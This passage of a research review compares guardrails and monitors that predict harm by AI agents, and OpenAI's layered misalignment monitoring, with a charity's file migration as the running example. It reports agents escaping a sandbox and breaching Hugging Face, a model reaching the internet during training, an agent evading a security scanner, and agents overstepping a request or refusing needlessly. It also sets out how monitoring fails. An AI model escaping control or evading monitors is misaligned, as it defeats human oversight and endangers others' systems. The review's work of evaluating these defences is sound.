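Tri-Guard also raises false alarms. Agents refused an average of 1.6% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks without a reviewer and 15.6% with Tri-Guard. For GPT-5.1, Tri-Guard raised the refusal rate on harmful tasks only from 77% to 81%. The problem seems smaller in everyday work, since agents did nearly as well with Tri-Guard as without it on the 51 ordinary tasks with no attack. Reviewing also takes time. One agent's average step took 7 seconds instead of 1.9, which would add about eight and a half minutes to a run of 100 steps.

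These are good results against attackers and people with bad intentions, but nobody in the charity's case is malicious. The tests are therefore weak evidence that Tri-Guard would detect a careless plan.

### Guardrails that write their own checks

A trained reviewer may miss a kind of harm that its training examples lacked. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, tried to solve this with EVOLVE, a guardrail that writes new checks as it meets new risks. It works roughly as follows:

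1. A language model reads the request and the intended actions, names the risk, and decides whether it needs a tool to check for it.
2. If so, it writes a short program. In one case, an agent was about to send money to an address it had found in a notepad, and the program checked whether the account was legitimate.
3. EVOLVE looks in its library for a similar tool and merges the two if it finds one.
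4. It runs the tool in an isolated environment, and a separate auditor looks for ten common kinds of security flaw.
5. The auditor repairs a flawed tool, and EVOLVE discards it if it still fails after three rounds.

The auditing was necessary because, with two of the language models, over 20% of the newly written tools contained security flaws on average. For programming tasks, auditing reduced the share with one model from 45% to 8%. But language models wrote the tools, audited them and judged the final result, so these figures would not include any flaw that all the models overlooked.

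Yang and colleagues compared EVOLVE with four other guardrails on three test sets, using four language models. They scored each guardrail by F1, which is high only if the guardrail catches most unsafe cases and most of its alarms are correct. EVOLVE scored highest in all twelve comparisons, with F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.92.

Another of their experiments shows what the tools contribute. They froze the library that EVOLVE had built from 252 recorded runs, then had GPT-4o judge the same runs with and without it. Their percentages imply that 155 of the runs were unsafe and 97 were safe. Without tools, GPT-4o caught 152 of the unsafe runs but raised false alarms on 91 of the safe ones. With tools, it caught 153 and raised 53 false alarms. So the tools hardly improved detection but made false alarms less common. More than half of the safe runs still set off an alarm, although the complete system,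 which also writes new tools, judged about 94% of these runs correctly. Because EVOLVE had built the library from the same runs, the experiment doesn't show how well old tools work on new cases.

EVOLVE's test scores may also overstate how well it reviews plans before they run. Two of the three test sets consist of recorded interactions, which include what happened after each action. If EVOLVE has only the user's request, it has to predict what the agent will do.

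A reviewer can also rewrite an unsafe plan. When a user told a simulated household robot to put a phone in the microwave, EVOLVE had the robot put the phone on a table. This is safer, but it is a different task, and the user might not want it. A reviewer that changes the goal should return the plan to the user for approval.

### Reviewing the whole plan at once

Tri-Guard checks each action as it comes up, so it can approve the first half of a plan that it would have rejected as a whole. *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang et al., 2025) introduces Safiron, which reviews plans before any action runs. Safiron converts plans from different agents into one format, flags the risky ones, names the type of risk and gives a reason.

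Few collections of dangerous plans exist to learn from, so the researchers generated their own. According to *DRAFT* (2026), their program writes a harmless series of steps, inserts a risk of a chosen type and difficulty, and uses an automatic scorer to remove poor examples. Huang and colleagues also built a test set, Pre-Exec Bench, with many tools and branching plans, and report that Safiron consistently outperformed strong alternatives on it.

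Safiron did much worse when Sun's group used it in place of Tri-Guard to guide an agent step by step. With Safiron guiding Qwen3-32B, attacks in a tool's result succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 6% for Tri-Guard, and the agent completed only 8% of the user's tasks. Safiron wasn't trained to guide revisions, so this isn't a fair test of whole-plan review, but it does show that a reviewer can be good at spotting risky plans without being much help in fixing them.

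Inserted risks may also differ from natural ones. A reviewer trained this way learns to find harmful additions to a sound plan, but the charity's plan is dangerous because of what it leaves out.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents in *LPS-Bench*, which includes dangers of this second kind. Some of its 570 simulated cases had malicious users, and others had ordinary users whose instructions were vague or mistaken. The failures they looked for included doing subtasks in a dangerous order, following instructions too literally, and guessing at missing details, all of which could happen in the storage plan. The agents often failed with both kinds of user, and adding safety instructions helped some models more than others. The tests score what an agent does during a run, but the list of failures would also help a reviewer reading a plan beforehand.

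### Decisions the agent has not made yet

A reviewer cannot judge a storage provider that the agent has not chosen. It is usually better to approve a condition, such as "any provider in this country that costs less than £1,000 a year", than to make the agent choose before it has seen the prices or the files.

Other gaps need an answer from the user before the run starts. In one case from Chen and colleagues, a user asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads" and tells the agent to pay with "the card we used last time". The agent has several cards and no list of names. It should ask about both, but in the example run it booked the tickets anyway. A reviewer could have found these gaps by reading the request, without knowing how the agent would behave.

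### When the agent does something else

A reviewer may approve a good plan that the agent then fails to carry out. This happened when He and colleagues tested an agent on arranging a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the right result in 6% of runs when nobody intervened and in 23% when users could correct its actions.

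Newer agents are much more capable, but they still depart from their written plans. The departures that Oota's group counted look mostly like mistakes or improvisation. The count does not measure how often an agent writes a reassuring plan while intending something else, which is probably harder to measure. In at least one case, an agent accurately described its own troubling conduct. OpenAI's long-running model stated openly that it was changing its approach to avoid a security scanner.

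A reviewer of single actions can compare the agent's explanation with the tool call, which is exactly what the software will carry out. Sun's group instructed the agents to explain each call in a sentence or two. Tri-Guard reads the explanation and the call, but not the model's hidden reasoning. The agent may leave something out of its explanation, but if it claims to be tidying up and its call deletes the backup folder, Tri-Guard can detect the mismatch. The charity's five lines contain no tool calls, so the manager can review only the agent's description.

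Detecting a problem in a plan doesn't prevent harm if the agent carries on anyway. Sun and colleagues found that existing guardrails detected about 59% of prompt injections on average, and that fewer than 37% of the detected attacks were blocked. So the conditions a reviewer sets are much more reliable if the software enforces them.

### What a review of the storage plan could catch

On Monday, a careful reviewer could find most of the danger in the charity's plan by questioning its second and fourth lines. She could send the plan back with changes so that the agent asks which folders must stay before it marks any, and deletes a folder only after comparing its copy with the original.

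The review doesn't have to be very reliable to be worthwhile. On the earlier figures, comparing the copies costs £20 and prevents an average loss of £90. If the manager spent £10 of her time on the review and noticed the missing comparison only one time in five, she would save £14 on average, which is more than the review costs.

She could not know on Monday that the copying would fail, or be sure that the agent would make the comparison it had promised. If the backups were in a folder with an uninformative name, she could also miss them as easily as an automated reviewer could.

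She can address that last doubt by limiting the agent's permissions. Instead of letting the agent delete files directly, the charity could give it a tool that deletes a folder only if a matching copy exists at the new provider. The backups would then survive a failed copy even if the agent forgot its plan or the manager approved the plan without reading it. The tool would not help if the agent copied everything correctly into an account that nobody at the charity could open.

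## Predicting harm while a plan is being carried out

Once the charity's agent starts work, its trajectory contains results that did not exist when the manager read its plan. A monitor can use these results, the request and the next proposed step to estimate whether the run is likely to cause harm, early enough for someone to prevent it.

Predicting harm while a plan is being carried out is harder than deciding whether the next step is acceptable. Suppose an agent is copying data to a new provider and tells the old one to close the account on Friday. Nothing is lost yet, so a guardrail that checks only that step has no basis for blocking it. A monitor that predicts harm should detect if the copying is unlikely to finish by then. But almost any run could go wrong somehow, so the monitor must also avoid interrupting ordinary work.

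### SafetyDrift

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a predictor on their rules for sensitive data, network access and irreversible actions. The rules place a run at one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A run in which the agent has read a password is elevated, for example, and becomes critical if the agent then executes code. Using 285 recorded runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet, they counted how often a run moved from each level to each of the others in one step.

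| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

A violated run stays violated. The model is a Markov chain, which means that the chances for the next step depend only on the current level and not on how the run reached it. Let vᵢ(h) be the probability that a run now at level i becomes a violation within h steps, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of moving from level i to level j in one step. Then

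vᵢ(h) = Pᵢ,violated + Σ Pᵢⱼ × vⱼ(h − 1)

where the sum runs over the levels j that are not yet violations. For a run at the mild level, the risk within one step is 13%. Within two steps it is

0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.235

The three terms cover a run that violates immediately, one that stays mild and then violates, and one that becomes elevated and then violates. Repeating the calculation gives about a 32% chance of a violation within three steps and 45% within five. Dhodapkar and Pishori report 46.3% for five steps, and the difference comes from rounding in the table.

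The Markov assumption isn't quite true. The current level alone predicts the next one correctly 75% of the time, compared with 84% for the last three levels together. But a version of the monitor that also used the previous level detected exactly the same share of violations, so the simplification seems to make little difference.

A critical run has only a 29.5% risk of violation within five steps, lower than the risk for a mild run. This is because most mild runs are communication tasks, where agents are about to send an email. The researchers therefore fitted a separate table for each of four types of task. The five-step risk from the mild level is 85% in communication tasks, while in system administration and debugging the risk is below 5% from every level. The researchers call a level with a risk above 85% a "point of no return", although someone can still stop the agent there.

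During a run, the monitor works out the level the proposed step would lead to, looks up the risk for that type of task, and intervenes if the risk is above a threshold. It can block the step, warn the agent, suggest an alternative or wait for a person. The look-up takes less than a microsecond. However, a language model has to classify about 15% of steps first, and that must take far longer.

On 72 runs set aside for testing, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms. When it was also given the three most recent actions, it caught 22 but raised 16.

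A much cruder monitor might have matched these results. Of the 186 violations in the study's 357 runs, 180 happened in communication or data-handling tasks. A monitor that ignored the agent's actions and raised an alarm at the start of every such task would have caught 97% of the violations, with false alarms on 12% of the safe runs. The test therefore doesn't show that monitoring the agent's steps predicts violations much better than knowing the type of task.

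The comparison with the language model is also uneven, because the same rules define SafetyDrift's levels and decide what counts as a violation. If the rules marked a harmless email as a leak, the test would record a miss when the language model correctly let it pass. The rules would probably also count the storage plan as a violation if the marked files included donors' records, even if every copy were perfect.

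More than half of the test runs were violations, presumably a far higher share than in ordinary use. If only one run in a hundred were harmful, a monitor with the same rates would raise about 95 correct alarms and 1,168 false ones in 10,000 runs, so about one alarm in 13 would be correct.

### DreamGuard

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, replaced the five levels with a summary that a neural network learns for itself. Before each step, DreamGuard works roughly as follows:

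1. A language model converts the request, the latest result and the proposed step into lists of numbers that represent their content.
2. A small network, called a world model, updates its summary of the run and predicts what the summary will be after the proposed step.
3. From the predicted summary, DreamGuard calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The hazard score is for harm that this step would do directly, and the prefix score is for harm that the run seems to be building towards.
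4. It combines the new scores with earlier prefix scores and decides whether to pass, hold or block the step.

The researchers first trained the world model to predict the result of each step as numbers rather than text. They then trained it on runs in which the first harmful step was marked. The target for the prefix score was 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 before that. DreamGuard therefore learns to warn of harm at most three steps ahead, although the summary can carry information from much earlier in the run.

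A single prefix score may be high by chance, so DreamGuard uses two averages of these scores. One is a running average that gives older scores less and less weight:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest prefix score

A larger β, which is between 0 and 1, makes DreamGuard remember for longer. The other is a plain average of the last few scores, which reacts faster to a sudden rise. If h is the hazard score, m the running average, r the recent average and the w's are weights, the combined score has the form

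S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂m)(1 − w₃r)

This "noisy-or" rule gives a high score if any one of the three is high, and it lets several moderate signals add up. If all the weights are 1, for example, scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 combine to 1 − (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.73. The two averages are based on the same prefix scores and partly count the same evidence twice, so this isn't a 73% probability of harm.

DreamGuard blocks the step if the hazard score reaches one limit. Otherwise, it holds the step if the combined score reaches a second limit, and lets it pass if not. A hold interrupts the run to allow a cautious response to weaker or accumulated evidence. To set the limits, Lin's group recorded the highest score from each of a set of safe runs. With 100 such runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the limit would be the fifth highest of these scores, so five of the runs would have set off an alarm.

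This works only if later runs resemble the ones used to set the limits. DreamGuard was trained on the SafetyDrift collection. On new runs from that collection, it caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. With the same limits, false alarms rose to 29% on AgentDojo, a test with planted instructions. On AgentDojo and two other test sets, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs.

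DreamGuard's early warnings did not carry over well from SafetyDrift to ASSE-Security either. On SafetyDrift, it intervened before the harmful step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security, which covers risks such as data leaks and stolen credentials, it did so in only 35%. A rival monitor intervened in time in 48% of those unsafe runs, but it raised false alarms on 36% of the safe runs, compared with DreamGuard's 10%. ASSE-Security is a somewhat unfair test of early warning, since many of its harms appear suddenly and may give no earlier sign.

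The SafetyDrift figures need caution for two further reasons. The percentages would fit a test with only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, in which one run changes the rate by almost four points. DreamGuard also inherits the collection's labels, and the label in one of Lin and colleagues' examples seems questionable. An agent asked to patch a vulnerable software package reads three files and runs four searches, and the combined score falls below 0.01. The score then jumps to 0.92 when the agent proposes to contact the public index of Python packages, and DreamGuard holds the step. The collection labels this step as harmful, but it looks like an ordinary part of the job.

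Lin's group also tested DreamGuard with a working agent built on GPT-5.1, on 100 cases from ASSE-Security with at most six steps each. Without a guardrail, 9 of the 48 unsafe cases ended safely, and the agent completed 49 of the 52 harmless tasks. With DreamGuard, 35 unsafe cases ended safely, and the agent completed 47 harmless tasks. The best competing guardrail, TS-Guard, did almost as well, with 32 unsafe cases ending safely and 47 harmless tasks completed. This test is better evidence that DreamGuard is useful than the results on recorded runs, but six steps are too few to test warnings about harm that develops slowly.

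DreamGuard's clearest advantage is speed. A check took 25 milliseconds on average, while two rivals that reason in text took between 5 and 19 seconds. But DreamGuard must be trained on runs in which the harmful steps are marked, and it cannot suggest a safer step. It outputs only a score and a decision, so whoever oversees the agent would have to work out what was wrong.

### A source of risk is not yet an unsafe run

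In the earlier prompt injection example, a web page contains an instruction for the charity's agent to email the donor list to a stranger. If the agent ignores the instruction and carries on comparing prices, the run contains a source of risk but is still safe. It becomes unsafe when the agent proposes to send the email. Similarly, a folder of backups among the marked files is a source of risk from the second line of the plan onwards, but the run is still safe if the agent recognises the folder and leaves it in place.

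*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a guardrail to answer these two questions separately. For each proposed step or finished run, the guardrail reports whether there is a source of risk, what type it is, and whether the agent's conduct is unsafe. The training runs came in groups of four. In the first, the agent makes a harmful choice at a marked step. The second and third are identical up to that step, but in the second the agent refuses, and in the third it recognizes the danger and finds a safe way to continue. In the fourth, an agent uses the same tools for a harmless task, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous.

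Guardrails often perform badly on either safe or unsafe examples. In Zheng's comparison, AgentDoG recognised 98.8% of unsafe examples but wrongly objected to almost three-quarters of the safe ones. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary small language model, accepted 98.9% of safe examples but missed 78% of unsafe ones. StepGuard's training gives more weight to whichever kind of example the model currently judges less accurately. The trained model judged 78% of safe examples and 86% of unsafe ones correctly.

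On two sets of live tasks with planted instructions, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77% on average, while the share of tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. It did less well on AgentHarm, where it reduced the harm score from 22.8 to 3.4 but also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 71% to 53%.

A predictor needs this distinction because a source of risk is often the only early warning, but its likelihood of leading to harm depends on the agent. A careful agent may handle nearly every planted instruction safely, while a careless one obeys half of them. Transition probabilities measured on one agent may therefore be wrong for another. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that the risk of going from mild to violated in one step was almost the same for Claude Sonnet (11.9%) and the smaller Claude Haiku (11.6%). However, they had only 19 runs with Haiku, and both models come from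 the same company.

### Scattered and delayed evidence

Even a monitor that understands the difference may fail to connect the relevant parts of a long run. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three patterns that make this difficult, all of which could occur in the storage example. Evidence can be sparse, like one error message among thousands of lines about successful copies. It can be delayed, like a notice to the provider on Monday that matters only on Friday. It can also be compositional, like the marked backups, the failed copy and the proposal to delete, which are alarming only in combination.

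TRACE has two parts. The first reads the whole run and compresses it into 16 lists of numbers, learning to keep the information that best helps distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. The second uses this summary while rereading the original run to judge whether the run is safe, so it can still use details that the summary leaves out. Without the summary, accuracy on one test set fell from 93% to 48%.

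Hong's group also tested how the length of the text affects TRACE. As the text grew from almost nothing to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's safety score fell only from about 79% to 76%, while the score of a rival, MAGE, fell from about 78% to 55%. MAGE updates a set of notes as the run goes on, and the researchers suggest that it has to discard details before it is clear which ones will matter.

A live monitor, like MAGE, has to judge a run before it ends, whereas TRACE judges finished runs. Hong and colleagues leave using TRACE during a run to future work. It could be rerun after every step, but each check would take longer than the last, and TRACE has learned to recognise only complete runs. If the facts are alarming only together, and the last of them appears when the agent proposes the harmful step, no monitor, however it is designed, can be confident before then, though it can report that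 the risk has risen.

### Tests of monitors and tests of agents

Several recent test sets concern harm that develops over a run. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) test how well monitors judge what an agent is doing, while *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests the agents themselves.

| Test set | What it measures | Runs | What the labels record | Does it score early warning? |
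|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTABench | Monitors, turn by turn | 1,139 | The first visible sign, the point of irreversible harm and the kind of risk | Yes |
| ATBench | Monitors, on finished runs | 1,000 | Whether the run is safe, with the source, failure and harm if it is not | No |
| BLINDSPOT | Agents | Over 2,500 | One of five outcomes | No |

PASTABench comes closest to testing prediction. In one of its runs, the first visible sign of risk comes when the system reports that some files are tagged as critical assets. The agent later bypasses a confirmation and deletes the files in bulk, which makes the harm irreversible. The monitor sees the run one turn at a time and should interrupt once the first sign appears but before the deletion. To get full marks, it must also name the exact kind of risk.

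Sun and colleagues tested 16 language models as monitors. The best, GPT-4o, got full marks on 41% of runs. It interrupted too early on 31% and too late on fewer than 1%, so it probably named the wrong risk in many of the other runs that fell short. When models mistimed an interruption, they were usually too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro interrupted before the first sign of risk in 64% of runs. None of the 16 is among the strongest models now, so newer ones may do better.

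Loaded words seem to explain some of the early interruptions. When the researchers replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro's interruption moved from too early to the right period in 115 runs. QwQ-32B had interrupted too early almost as often, but its interruption moved to the right period in only 27 runs. The result shows that the loaded words had been misleading Gemini. Sun's group also concludes that Gemini follows the developing risk better without them, which may be right.

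Every run in PASTABench leads to a hazard, because the researchers had a language model play an agent that puts efficiency before safety. The test therefore can't show how often a monitor would interrupt a run that was going to end well. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, since it was the main annotator of the signs and harmful steps. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the second annotator and still did badly, and human checkers agreed with about 90% of the labels.

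ATBench contains 503 safe runs and 497 unsafe ones. A program generated the runs, often in pairs based on the same scenario, with the agent handling the risk properly in one and badly in the other. Some contain a danger that takes effect only several turns after it appears. GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of the unsafe runs, but its other figures imply that it also labelled about 40% of the safe ones as unsafe. It identified the type of failure in only 13.5% of the unsafe runs. Gemini 3 Flash mislabelled fewer of the safe runs, about 18%, but missed 29% of the unsafe ones.

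A monitor with a perfect score on ATBench might still be useless during a run, because it might detect harm only from its consequences. Zheng and colleagues found that skill at judging finished runs does not guarantee skill at judging single steps. AgentDoG had a higher average F1 score than the language model it was built from on finished runs (78 compared with 63), but a lower one on single steps (61 compared with 69).

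### What BLINDSPOT measures

In BLINDSPOT, simulated users talk to an agent that can use tools. Many of them try to get it to break a policy, and they adapt to its answers. A user might first ask for a summary of an internal sales report, then ask for individual customers' records, claim that a manager has approved it, and finally ask the agent to send everything to an outsider. Runs average about 15 turns.

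Asif and colleagues classify the result by what the agent did and what the policy allowed at that moment, so an expired permission does not count. The agent can complete an allowed action safely or refuse it needlessly, and it can refuse a forbidden action correctly or complete it unsafely. A fifth outcome covers runs that a technical failure left unresolved.

The agents compare differently when needless refusal is counted separately from safe conduct. Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe completion rate of 4% but a needless refusal rate of 17%, while Llama-3.3-70B's rates were 7% and 10%. Some agents did worse on both measures. Mistral Large 3's rates were 58% and 33%, so an agent that often refuses is not necessarily careful.

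These results are preliminary and are weak evidence of how often harm happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the attacks and the collection has more than 500 runs for each outcome. They also do not show whether a monitor could have predicted the unsafe completions. They do help to set up a monitor, because an agent that seldom completes forbidden requests needs fewer interruptions than one that completes half of them.

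### Marking the first sign with hindsight

Annotators usually decide where the first sign of harm appeared after reading how the run ended. To an annotator who knows that a charity lost its backups, even a folder called "archive7" in the file list looks like a warning, and a monitor tested against that annotation would be penalized for not flagging it.

Annotators also disagree about where harm begins. For ASSE-Security, two people reviewing the runs for Lin and colleagues chose the same harmful step in about 80% of cases and came within one step in about 90%. A one-step difference matters because DreamGuard's average lead on that set was only 0.6 steps, which seems to include runs without an early warning as zeros. A person settled the disagreements before the test, which made the labels consistent, but some could still be wrong.

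Invented runs may also make the warning signs too clear. Zheng's program discarded any plan in which no single step could be identified as unsafe. This is sensible for training, but it removes cases where harm builds up with no obvious turning point. Real runs also contain irrelevant errors, interruptions and half-explained requests, which a program inventing a run might leave out.

Better labels would record what a careful assessor could have known at each turn. Annotators could read the run one turn at a time and estimate the risk before seeing the next turn. This would be slower, and their estimates would sometimes turn out wrong, but it would test monitors against foreseeable harm instead of hindsight.

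### When to interrupt

PASTABench counts a warning before the first visible sign as an error, but in practice whether an early warning is a mistake depends on what the interruption costs. On the earlier figures, asking the charity's manager a question costs £10 and is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the £2,000 loss, so it can be justified before anything has gone wrong.

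An alarm that ends the whole task costs much more. The charity would give up a £3,000 saving to avoid a £2,000 loss, so unless it could restart the task, it would be better off ignoring the monitor even if the loss were certain. DreamGuard's separate limits for holding and blocking help with this, because a monitor can reasonably hold a step on weaker evidence if someone can quickly approve the step.

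Lead time measured in steps can also be misleading. In the Tri-Guard tests, one agent took about 1.9 seconds per step without a reviewer. At that speed, SafetyDrift's 3.7 steps of warning would give the manager about seven seconds, barely enough time to read the message. If the monitor pauses the run, however, she has as long as she needs. A warning at the last moment may then be enough for a harm that happens only when the agent acts, such as deleting the backups.

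An earlier warning is useful when stopping late would leave the work in a bad state, such as a half-finished database migration, or when the agent could still choose another method.

The notice to close the old account is harder still, because the agent stops on Thursday without withdrawing it. SafetyDrift and DreamGuard make a prediction when the agent proposes a step, so they would have to react either to the notice on Monday or to the agent's final report. Otherwise, a separate check would have to keep running after the agent has stopped and look for processes the agent started that are still under way.

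## Monitoring of agents in actual use

Researchers usually test a monitor on a few hundred or a few thousand recorded runs, but a company that monitors its agents at work may have millions to cover. The company has to decide which runs should get an expensive check and who will respond to alarms overnight.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes how the company monitors its most advanced models for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. Four automated layers come before the human responders. The early layers are cheap to run and examine a great deal, leaving only the remaining cases for the more expensive later layers. NDTV Profit and a Spanish-language report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, explain what each layer does. In the table, Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and frontier training is reinforcement learning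 (training by reward) of the most capable models.

| Layer | What it examines | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns inside the model as it works | Monitored work other than frontier training and internal Codex use |
| AI reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Whatever the probes flag, a random 5% of what they don't, and the work that skips the probes |
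| Investigating agent | The agent's whole history; it can also run code in isolation | Cases the reviewer flags |
| Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents | Flagged cases from sensitive work, including training, evaluations and internal Codex use |
| Human responders | The evidence collected so far, and the affected systems | Cases that an automated security investigator escalates |

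Activation probes are small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It isn't yet sure that they detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they clear. This sample gives a rough measure of what the probes miss. If it turned up 3 bad cases in a month, the probes would probably have cleared about 60, and the reviewer would not have seen about 57 of them.

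For frontier training and internal Codex use, the AI reviewer runs at the end of each of the agent's turns, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes for this work. In training, the agent does not wait for the result. Such checks are adequate for harm that builds up over hours, but an agent can delete a folder in a second, so the charity would still need a guardrail that acts before the deletion to protect its backups.

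The investigating agent comes in two versions. One looks for security incidents that may need someone to intervene, such as an escape from a sandbox. The other looks for behavior that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI treats monitoring as one of several protections and says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

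At OpenAI, high-priority alerts usually reach security and training staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically. But false alarms limit how freely OpenAI can wake people. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work page staff only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off pages for internal Codex use. It is building a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

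### The replay and the September escape

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the recorded behaviour. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

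These are OpenAI's own figures, and no outside body has published a validation of them. Replaying a known case is also weak evidence about new ones, since the next serious incident may look quite different. OpenAI expanded the system because of this incident, so it would be surprising if the system failed to recognise it.

The replay also tests two changes at once, because it uses newer monitors and OpenAI acknowledges that it had no misalignment monitors running on the internal evaluations in which the incident began. The old monitors might also have raised the alarm if they had been turned on. An early alert helps only if somebody reads it. The July agents were taking an evaluation, and Diario TI reports that alerts from evaluations page staff only during working hours. An alert on a Friday evening might have gone unread until Monday, after the 30 hours had run out.

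A case from September is better evidence, because nobody knew about it in advance. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days. The monitors probably shortened the escape, though they did not prevent it. We cannot tell from one success how many other incidents they missed.

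### What an outside test found

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. They examined the version in use until 21 July, before the expansion. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They also found faults in the rules for when to run a check. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. The exercise was a pilot, and OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from the published summary.

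The Indian Express lists four ways monitoring can fail, which METR identified in a simpler monitor: a harmful action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, go undetected by it, or reach a human reviewer who wrongly clears it. Monitoring stops a harmful action only if all four stages work. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, monitoring stops only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of harmful actions. Improving the language model that does the reviewing would help with only one of the four stages.

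OpenAI says that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those built on two sister models, Terra and Luna, although part of the gap arose because it had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. It has not published its detection rates.

### False alarms when harm is rare

As with SafetyDrift, most of a monitor's alarms will be false if harmful runs are rare enough, and this is true even of a much more accurate monitor. Let b be the share of runs that are harmful, s the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and f the share of safe runs that set it off by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

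sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and one run in 10,000 is harmful. A million runs would then divide up as follows.

| | Harmful runs | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

One alarm in 102 is correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 1,680 hours, roughly a working year for one person. That is about 17 hours for every harmful run found. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one safe run in 10,000.

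A reviewer who has cleared a hundred harmless alarms in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully, which may do more harm than the wasted hours. If the monitor flags 99 of 100 harmful runs and the reviewer wrongly clears one in five of those, the system stops only about 79.

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show how many harmful runs a monitor misses. Snowflake, a company that sells data storage and analysis software, mentions 98.2% accuracy in connection with the fast models it plans to use to detect dangerous activity. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

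Snowflake's detector reads a whole session of an agent's work and looks mainly for users who direct agents towards cyber misuse. Reviewers checked 610 internal sessions that it had flagged. They confirmed 21 detections (about 3.4%) and found that 561 sessions (92%) were authorised engineering and security work. Two more were candidates, and 26 needed further context. Even if all 28 turned out to be real, only 8% of the alarms would have been correct.

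These figures come from the vendor, Snowflake, which says they don't represent accuracy in production. The reviewers used conservative criteria and looked only at flagged sessions, so the count doesn't show what the detector missed. Independent figures from live use are scarce. But the result is roughly what one would expect from the calculation, and it reflects poorly on Snowflake, which published it.

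Most of Snowflake's false alarms came from legitimate work that involved the same actions as an attack, such as reviewing defences or checking permissions. The detector's confidence poorly predicted which alarms were real. The charity's agent would also cause false alarms, because copying thousands of records to an outside company and deleting the originals looks like theft followed by sabotage unless the monitor knows that the manager asked for it.

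### How much a second check helps

Using several layers of monitoring is a natural response to false alarms. Suppose a second monitor, as good as the one in the table, examines all 10,098 alarms. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, it flags 98 harmful runs and 100 safe ones. About half of the remaining alarms are correct, and review time falls from 1,680 hours to 33.

Two monitors are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes, though. If both tend to flag bulk deletions, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. If it confirmed half of them, about 5,000 would remain. Giving the second check different evidence therefore matters more than using a more capable model. OpenAI's later layers do have different evidence, because they can read the agent's full history and compare it with network logs.

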